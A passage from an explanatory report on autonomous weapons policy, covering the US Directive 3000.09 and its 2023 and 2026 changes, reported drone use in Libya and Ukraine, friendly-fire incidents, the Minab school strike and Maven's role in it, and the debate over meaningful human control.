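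Israel's Harop, a later version of the radar-hunting Harpy, has a communications link that lets an operator choose the target. The Air Force similarly added an option for human control to LOCAAS, as Britain did to Brimstone. But the original Harpy remained in use, and when Scharre published his book in 2018, he knew of no other fully autonomous loitering munition in service.

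## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012–2026

The US military made separate decisions about LOCAAS, the Army's loitering missile and the combat drones. On 21 November 2012 the Department of Defense issued a common policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, signed by Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, no other country had published such a detailed policy.

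The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to approve most of them and lists what those officials must check. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the approval requirement.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

The directive's stated purpose is to assign responsibilities and to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive, and he built his later analysis of risk on the same distinction between how likely a failure is and how much harm it does.

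Scharre has since written at length about the Patriot shootdowns, so they may well have influenced the directive, though neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 revision mentions any accident. Some provisions closely match what went wrong in 2003. The 2012 text required controls that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text added that the controls should clearly indicate which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. An officer who readied launchers without realising they would then fire needed this information. But an engineer could have arrived at the same rule from general safety practice, so the resemblance is only circumstantial evidence of influence.

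The directive also set out what developers were allowed to build. The 2012 text allowed semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force and permitted supervised weapons for certain kinds of defence. Human Rights Watch suggests that the more specific procedures of 2023 may even speed up the development of autonomous weapons. Rules that limit weapons can also encourage their development, since a company is more likely to invest in a weapon if it knows what the Pentagon will require.

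### What every weapon has to meet

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch objects that it is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

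Some flexibility makes sense, because a Phalanx gun can't wait for a person to approve each shot, while having someone merely watch a screen may be too little protection when a weapon is searching a town. But because the standard is so flexible, developers need the more specific requirements to determine whether a design has failed.

The weapon has to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and they must test again after software changes to make sure the safety features still work. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense also requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This could address distribution shift, but only if someone notices the change.

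The directive requires a weapon to stay within the intended time and area, or else to stop or get further input from its operator. This rule limits the damage a weapon can do even when it recognizes targets poorly, much as the Hague rule did for drifting mines.

The services must certify that operators have learned to use the weapon with appropriate care, and must periodically review the training so that crews and commanders understand the weapon's limitations. The Patriot crews lacked this kind of training, although requiring it doesn't guarantee that it will be good.

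### Senior review and the exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must also approve it before fielding, but at that stage the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The 2023 directive exempts four groups from these approvals:

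- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

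Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require a programme to document why it is exempt.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate their attacks. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use the drones only in that way, they are semi-autonomous under the directive, whatever their software could do. The remaining safeguard is the directive's order to commanders not to use a weapon in a way that would need senior approval unless it has that approval.

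It is hard to know how well the review works because there is no public record of its results. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Developers may have avoided proposing risky weapons because they would need approval, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted.

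### Reviewing an imaginary munition

Suppose a company offers the Army a loitering munition that can fly for two hours, use a camera and a neural network to look for mobile missile launchers, and attack one without human approval.

If an operator always had to choose its targets, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. It needs the review if the company adds a mode that lets it choose targets by itself when its radio link fails. The defensive exemptions don't apply, because the munition searches for launchers instead of defending something against an attack.

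Before formal development, the officials would check whether the design lets people exercise judgment over the attack. The operator might draw a box on a map, enter a time limit and decide whether intelligence about launchers in the box is good enough to justify an attack. If the munition lost satellite navigation and could no longer tell whether it was inside the box, it would have to stop or ask the operator. If its radio were also jammed, it would need a safe way to end its flight.

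The officials must also check that the design and the plans for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets". The search-area model gives an idea of how large the box could be. If the munition meets confusable objects at a density of ρ per square kilometre and wrongly accepts each with probability q, keeping the chance of a wrong attack at or below p requires an area of no more than

A = −ln(1 − p)/(ρq).

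If ρq is 0.001 per km², the value invented earlier, a 5% limit allows a box of about 51 km² and a 1% limit allows about 10 km², assuming the munition doesn't meet a real launcher first. A munition that could search 1,000 km² might have to stay within a small part of that area.

The directive doesn't specify p. It requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, so two sets of officials could approve very different boxes. It also doesn't limit how many munitions may fly at once. If the Army launched 20, each with its own 51 km² box and a 5% chance of a wrong attack, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be about 64%, assuming their errors were independent. Officials could consider this when they review plans for using the weapon, but the directive doesn't require them to.

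The test team would then play the enemy. It might hide launchers under nets, park them beside lorries, build decoys and jam the radio. The Army could not fly enough munitions at real vehicles to show that wrong attacks are very rare. Simulations could provide enough trials if they resembled the places where the Army would fight.

Before fielding, the company and the Army would have to show that trained operators could use the controls and that engineers could reprogram the munition quickly if it did something unexpected. Quick reprogramming is especially useful when every munition shares a flaw, though it cannot fix munitions already in the air. The officials would also need a completed legal review.

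After approval, the Army would need a new review to move the munition from a desert to a European countryside full of farm vehicles, or to add supply trucks to its targets, if the change was substantial enough to fall outside what the officials had approved. A working group can advise on whether it is. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review. This would probably happen during a war, when commanders would most want the munition even though engineers would have the least time to test it.

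### What changed in 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| What the testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages people or objects operators did not mean to target | Force against people or objects commanders or operators did not mean to target |
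| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not choose new targets if communications fail | No separate rule |
| Exempt supervised defences | Crewed bases and platforms | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |

The limit on area is probably the most useful addition, because under the 2012 wording a munition could have stayed within its time limit and still searched far beyond the place its commander intended. The check on risks to non-targets and the definition of a "specific target group" are also new.

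Human Rights Watch thought the new definition of an unintended engagement might be narrower. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. On this reading, an attack on a civilian would still count, but a strike that hit its intended target and wrecked the water supply next to it might not. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon wrongly targeted.

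Both sides are partly right. A missile that is fired at an airliner but misses and does no damage now counts as an unintended engagement, which it would not have under the literal wording of 2012. This is an improvement, because near misses are useful warnings. But the old wording made it easier to count harm to things near the target. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, so the wrecked water supply would still count if the damage went beyond what was allowed. The dispute is mainly about harm below that threshold, where the definition does seem to have narrowed.

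Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone could not start choosing its own targets if its communications link failed. The 2023 revision dropped this rule. The omission is probably less serious than it looks, because the revision's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with a mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to switch to such a mode would therefore still need senior review. However, the old rule was an explicit instruction to designers, which was easier to understand and harder to dispute.

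The waiver may have become broader in 2023. The 2012 version let an urgent need excuse a weapon from the other checks but not from the legal review, and the 2023 version doesn't make an exception for the legal review. However, a separate section of the 2023 text requires legal reviews under other directives that the waiver doesn't mention, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the duty remains.

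The exemption for supervised defences now extends to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, which weakens the original reason for it. A crew may die if the ship's gun fires too late, but if a weapon fails to protect an empty boat, the military mostly loses equipment. The people who could die from a mistake are therefore those nearby. The 2023 text also lets the defending weapon be away from the base it protects, so its operators may be less able to notice that something has gone wrong.

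Human Rights Watch also complained that the Pentagon had removed several references to "control" and weakened "ensure" to "sufficient confidence". The official said that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". "Sufficient confidence" is more accurate, since no amount of testing can ensure that a complex weapon never makes a wrong attack. But officials decide how much confidence is "sufficient", just as they decide how much judgment is "appropriate".

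### New doctrine and a new deadline in 2026

The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor it. According to NDTV, it also warns that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's opponents "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The military has not released the document, but Bloomberg reporters have read it.

These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast, not permission to field anything. Elsewhere the doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for attacks whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement can only be true if "AI" excludes older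 systems such as Phalanx, which has been able to select targets under human supervision since 1980. Extending supervised operation from last-second defence to planned attacks, which the doctrine mainly covers, would be new.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which was due by 3 September. The White House memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that definition to weapons, it would restore some of what Human Rights Watch found missing in 2023. A search munition that nobody can recall would probably not meet the definition.

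The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have revised the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it has not, the 2023 text remains in force.

Michael Horowitz used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, he finds more continuity than change in the memorandum and considers an update sensible because the technology is changing so fast. People inside the department had expected one anyway. He doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

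A dispute with the AI company Anthropic had already damaged that trust. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Within the military, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, was also cautious. He told a conference that he could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but set a condition close to the directive's own purpose, that people must first be confident AI would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

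### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. Unknown drones had been flying over American bases, and commanders had complained that approvals were slow. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. Anyone who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office.

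The memo also shortens the reviews. Lawyers should generally finish theirs within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations, according to the Pentagon's press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

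Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the new version requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections were mostly about which lawyers handle the reviews, but they also removed a line about how a review before fielding would be coordinated.

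Recording the harm caused by delay corrects a bias toward caution. An official who approves a weapon that then shoots down a friendly aircraft can expect an inquiry, while one who spends months on an approval may never hear about the soldiers the weapon would have protected. But the memo could overcorrect, because an overworked official may find it easier to approve a request than to write an explanation for their superiors.

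Directive 3000.09 already exempts most supervised defences against drones from senior review, so oversight of these weapons depends more on the safety and legal reviews. Reusing an earlier safety review makes sense for the same weapon in the same conditions. But if the Army tests a gun at a desert base and then moves it to one beside a civilian airport, there are many more aircraft it could mistake for a drone, even though the weapon and its use against drones are unchanged. Whether the new location counts as a material change may matter more than the speed of the legal review.

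### Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after he signed the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command under the plan.

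Under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command is to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs legislation. The memo suggests that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

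The command is supposed to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, many of which could be remotely controlled or semi-autonomous despite the command's name. The plan doesn't change who may choose a target, and the commander would have to follow Directive 3000.09 like any other. The command is more likely to affect safety through the number of weapons it fields. If weapons share a flaw, the harm grows with the number in use, and an organisation that exists to field many weapons quickly has less reason to wait for rare errors to appear.

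### Speed in combat and speed in approval

Supporters of these changes argue that long procedures would put the United States at a disadvantage while capable adversaries adopt AI. Critics say officials are weakening safeguards that earlier accidents showed were necessary. The 2026 documents support parts of both views. None of them repeals the limits on time and area, the testing or the senior review, but they all push officials to adopt AI faster.

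The argument from speed often combines the need to react quickly in combat with the need to field weapons quickly. A few seconds can decide whether a ship survives, which is why the directive has always exempted supervised defences from senior review. That review happens before development and again before fielding, usually long before any battle, so it does not slow down a weapon in combat. It can delay a useful weapon's arrival, which matters for defences against drones because drones already threaten bases.

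There is little public evidence that the review has delayed offensive weapons that search for targets. If no weapon had been required to undergo it by 2019, it can't have held many up in its first seven years, except by discouraging companies from proposing them. For the same reason, nobody can point to a dangerous weapon that the review stopped. The accidents and the search-area model still give good reasons to keep it for a munition like the imaginary one, which could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed a mistake. The Pentagon could shorten the wait for a counter-drone gun without giving up that review for search munitions.

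If the Pentagon issues a revised directive, the limit on area and the check on risks to non-targets will deserve more attention than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could keep that phrase and still allow much riskier weapons by removing the limit or the check.

### The British wording

Britain also avoids a fixed rule about who must approve each attack. In a 2022 policy statement on military AI, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It accepted that people could be involved either by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits in advance. The British and American standards both depend on the circumstances, though "meaningful" sounds stricter than the American "appropriate". The imaginary munition, confined to a small area for a short time, could plausibly meet either standard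 without anyone approving its choice of target.

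## Self-targeting weapons in combat, 2020–2026

A munition much like the imaginary one may already have been used in combat in Libya. In March 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli broke out of the besieged capital and pursued the retreating troops of its rival, the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN Panel of Experts described the pursuit in a report a year later, and news outlets soon suggested that killer robots might have attacked people for the first time.

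### What the UN reported from Libya

The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the Panel's account. The Panel wrote that larger armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

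That sentence describes how the drones were set up. It does not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without a pilot, and the "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought it reasonable to say that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones, read the passage as heavily implying that the drones had used machine learning to find targets.

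The Panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out. According to an article in The Verge that Rešlová reprints, the report said that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. But in the Panel's text, those words seem to refer to the Pantsir air defence systems on Haftar's side. Their crews may well have died too, but howitzers and long-range rockets were also used in the offensive, so any particular death would be hard to attribute to a Kargu-2.

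STM's statements don't settle the matter, because the company had a commercial reason to emphasize the drone's autonomy before the controversy and a political reason to play it down afterwards. It had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

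The Tripoli forces wanted to hit retreating fighters and convoys, and the Panel's passage mentions no attack on anything else. Libya would therefore not be a known case of unintended engagement even if the drones did choose their own targets.

### Why jamming favours machine vision

Most small attack drones in the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 depend on a pilot, who may be many kilometres away. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies, and has a large advantage over the pilot's signal because the drone flies towards the jammer and away from the pilot.

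If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful and transmit in all directions, the jammer's noise at the drone is (D/d)² times as strong as the pilot's signal, where D is the drone's distance from the pilot and d its distance from the jammer. A drone 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer therefore receives noise 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. If that is the most its radio can tolerate, the pilot loses control there, when a drone flying at 100 km/h is still 36 seconds from the jammer. Hills, trees and buildings can also cut the link when the drone descends.

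Machine vision can guide the drone through those last seconds. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle in the video. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, finds the best match in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. It can do this without identifying what the object is. If the vehicle passes behind smoke or trees, the software can lock on to a similar one beside it.

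A drone that searches for its own targets needs software trained to recognise types of object, such as tanks. It scans the ground and attacks when the software scores an object as a close enough match. This makes it an autonomous weapon, because no person chose the specific target, whereas a drone that follows a target marked by its pilot is semi-autonomous.

ARI, the American advocacy group, considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because a jammed drone may be useless without it. ARI also notes that the risk of an unintended engagement is highest then, since nobody can recall the weapon. Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio noise can't affect. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot watch until impact.

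### What is documented in Ukraine

Drones that home in on a marked target are well documented. Ukrainian companies openly sell guidance modules for them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used such drones.

The evidence for drones that search for their own targets is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its drones had attacked on a small scale without human approval. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy weapon. The agency's engineers could examine the computer in a captured drone, but that would be better evidence of what the drone could do than of what Russian crews had let it do. As late as November 2026, A News noted that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in individual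 attacks.

The two types carry very different risks of a wrong attack. A drone that searches a strip 200 metres wide for 15 minutes at 60 km/h covers 3 km². With two civilian lorries per square kilometre and an error rate of one in 100, as in the LOCAAS example, it has about a 6% chance of a wrong attack. A drone that follows a pilot's mark for 36 seconds has far fewer chances to find something else.

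Friendly vehicles could be a bigger problem than lorries. Russia and Ukraine both use many vehicles of Soviet design, so software that recognises a model of tank perfectly may be unable to tell which side it belongs to. Suppose the same drone strayed and searched over its own side, where there was one such tank every 2 km², and identified nine out of ten of them as targets. The chance of a wrong attack would be about 74%. (All these figures are invented.) Better recognition would raise that chance, because the drone would miss fewer friendly tanks. The practical safeguard is a search area that contains only the enemy's vehicles, and navigation that still works when the enemy jams satellite signals.

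### Why there are no confirmed accidents

There appears to be no publicly verified case since 2020 of a drone striking the wrong object while searching for targets by itself, and no military appears to have published an error rate for such drones in combat. The best-known figures from Ukraine are success rates. A 2025 CSIS study estimated that machine guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The remaining 20–30% could include crashes, duds and near misses as well as hits on the wrong vehicle.

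Outsiders would find it hard to recognise a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon. The drone usually destroys its own computer when it explodes, and the wreckage lies on a battlefield that independent investigators can't safely visit. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 operating on its own "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Investigators couldn't tell from a crater beside a bus whether software chose the bus, a pilot misidentified it, or a pilot hit it on purpose.

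Investigators would also have to find out what the operator meant to hit. The operator knows the intended target but may not know what the weapon struck, because jamming may have cut the video before impact. The operator's unit may not know about the mistake either, and if it does, it has reason to keep the data secret. A recording that showed how the software chose the wrong object could help the enemy fool the software.

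The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. If such drones had made 100 wrong attacks, each with a 1% chance of becoming a publicly verified case, there would still be a 37% chance that the public record contained none. Armies could collect better evidence for their own use by having the control station save the last image it received, the drone's mode and any target the pilot marked. Investigators could then at least tell whether a drone had strayed from a marked target or had never been given one.

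### The Gettysburg and the F-15Es over Kuwait

Air defence accidents are easier to investigate because the crew that fired and its equipment usually survive. The Navy published its inquiry into the cruiser Gettysburg in December 2025, almost a year after the ship fired at two friendly jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman.

The attack took about a minute. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the second SM-2 missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet that survived, while its crew were deciding whether to eject. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

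A legal officer in the carrier group, but outside the cruiser, noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a contact that others were treating as an incoming cruise missile. Soon afterwards, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

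The investigators mostly blamed the captain's decision to fire, but Breaking Defense reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. These findings resemble those on the Patriot crews of 2003.

Other causes went back well before that night. According to Air Force Times, the 152-page report describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists as causes too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision strongly enough. Banning automatic fire would not remove any of these causes.

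Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, air defences in Kuwait shot down three US Air Force F-15E jets. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had fired on the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to a Fox News report in WOWO's *Israeli National Gymnastics Team Suspends All Activities After Iranian Counterattack* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

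Kuwait's defence ministry first said only that several American aircraft had crashed and that it was working with US forces on the circumstances. The Kuwaiti army said it had efficiently intercepted "hostile aerial targets" that morning, without specifying what they were. The American account has not changed since. Months later, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets under friendly fire.

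These accounts establish which side fired, but not whether a person or a machine chose the targets. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically, but that doesn't establish that a Patriot hit the jets or what mode it was in. The loss of three aircraft suggests that the problem was not obvious after the first shot. Several crews may have shared the same wrong picture of the airspace, or one crew may have repeated its mistake. The incident is good evidence that fratricide remains a danger in crowded airspace, but it provides almost no evidence about autonomy until an inquiry identifies the weapon and its mode and publishes its IFF records.

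### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Early reports, including The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), put the death toll at 175 or more. Later reports put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation printed in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry and could not share everything they knew. They said the school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps military compound, and that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school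 from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a clear picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the picture was older or poorer than reported, or the people who looked at it did not recognise a school.

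The site then went into Maven, the Pentagon's AI system, which by 2026 combined more than 150 kinds of data and helped staff analyse images and plan attacks. Target lists that used to take hours of work now took several minutes. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault.

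The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation, citing three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did include alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the failure was partly the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a machine's correct warning. Both accounts could be true if different staff used different software, or if people who never saw the alerts assumed that no alert meant the data was sound.

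The Minab strike would count as machine selection only if software had identified the building as a military target or put it on the strike list without a person's decision. No published finding shows that either happened. The wrong label was years old, and officials told The Washington Post that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The strike therefore fits the definition of a correctly executed attack on a wrongly listed target.

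The officials did not specify whether software or staff recommended striking the site on the first day. They said that after it entered Maven with other candidates, it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". If software ranked the sites, it may have helped put the school on the first day's list, but people had already misidentified the site and people still had to approve it. Headlines about an "AI kill chain" are misleading if readers take them to mean that a machine picked out a school.

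In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's findings are not binding.

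Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release. The report does not appear to have come out, so most of what is known about Maven's role comes from people who may have careers or contracts to protect.

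### Caution under combat pressure

In August 2021 the ICRC said that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close human supervision. By November 2026 the ICRC was warning that the risks had intensified throughout the year, according to A News. The public cases explain part of that concern, but they contain more evidence that checks on targets had weakened than that machines were choosing the targets.

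Minab is the clearest example of a military losing the caution it had gained from an earlier accident. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent such mistakes. Defense Secretary Hegseth later cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the school in Minab. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the error. The caution that followed Kabul lasted a few years, until a change of leadership and the preparations for a fast war removed much of it.

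The accident also led Palantir to add functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. According to NDTV, several targeting experts have suggested a simpler automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps. Automating such checks seems easy to defend because their mistakes mostly waste time, as long as staff don't treat a target as verified just because the software flagged nothing.

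Makers of small drones have at least occasionally discussed the danger. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike. The developer's warning is useful, but it isn't evidence of what the company's drones require before they attack. There is little public evidence on search areas and abort functions in Ukraine, and a maker's description of a safeguard doesn't establish that crews leave it switched on.

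An abort function also can't do much when jamming cuts the radio link, which is the situation engineers built machine vision for. When Britain sent Brimstone missiles to Afghanistan, it could require someone to watch every attack until impact because the insurgents had little ability to jam the weapon. In Ukraine, the same rule would stop many radio-controlled drones from finishing their attacks, because jamming cuts the link just before they reach their targets. Letting a drone finish an attack on a marked vehicle is a concession to jamming, but navies made the same concession long ago with the Harpoon, for a much longer flight. Letting the drone look for a different vehicle after losing the marked one would be a much larger step.

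ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defences. This would slow down a drone that needs human approval to attack, but could not work on one that has lost its link. It would not have saved the school, because the planners had far more than five seconds, and the Tomahawk's data link does not help when everyone involved believes the target is correct.

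## Meaningful human control, 2013–2026

ARI's five-second figure is an attempt to quantify how much human involvement in an attack is enough. Diplomats have debated the same question since 2013, mostly using the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase spread quickly because few people would oppose it, but those who endorse it often disagree about which weapons it would allow.

### From a campaign paper to the United Nations

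The British campaign group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what that control consisted of and argued that people should have it over each individual attack.

In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff explained meaningful human control with two premises. The first was that almost nobody accepts a machine that uses force with no human control at all. The second was that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't have real control. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude this case.

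States took up the subject the same year as the British paper, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including one that humans can't delegate their responsibility to machines. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

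At the treaty's 2021 Review Conference, a majority of states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing those negotiations. An American proposal to work on a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

Leaving "meaningful human control" undefined probably helped states with opposed aims keep talking, but the undefined phrase is much less useful to a navy deciding whether it may lay a mine.

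### What control might consist of

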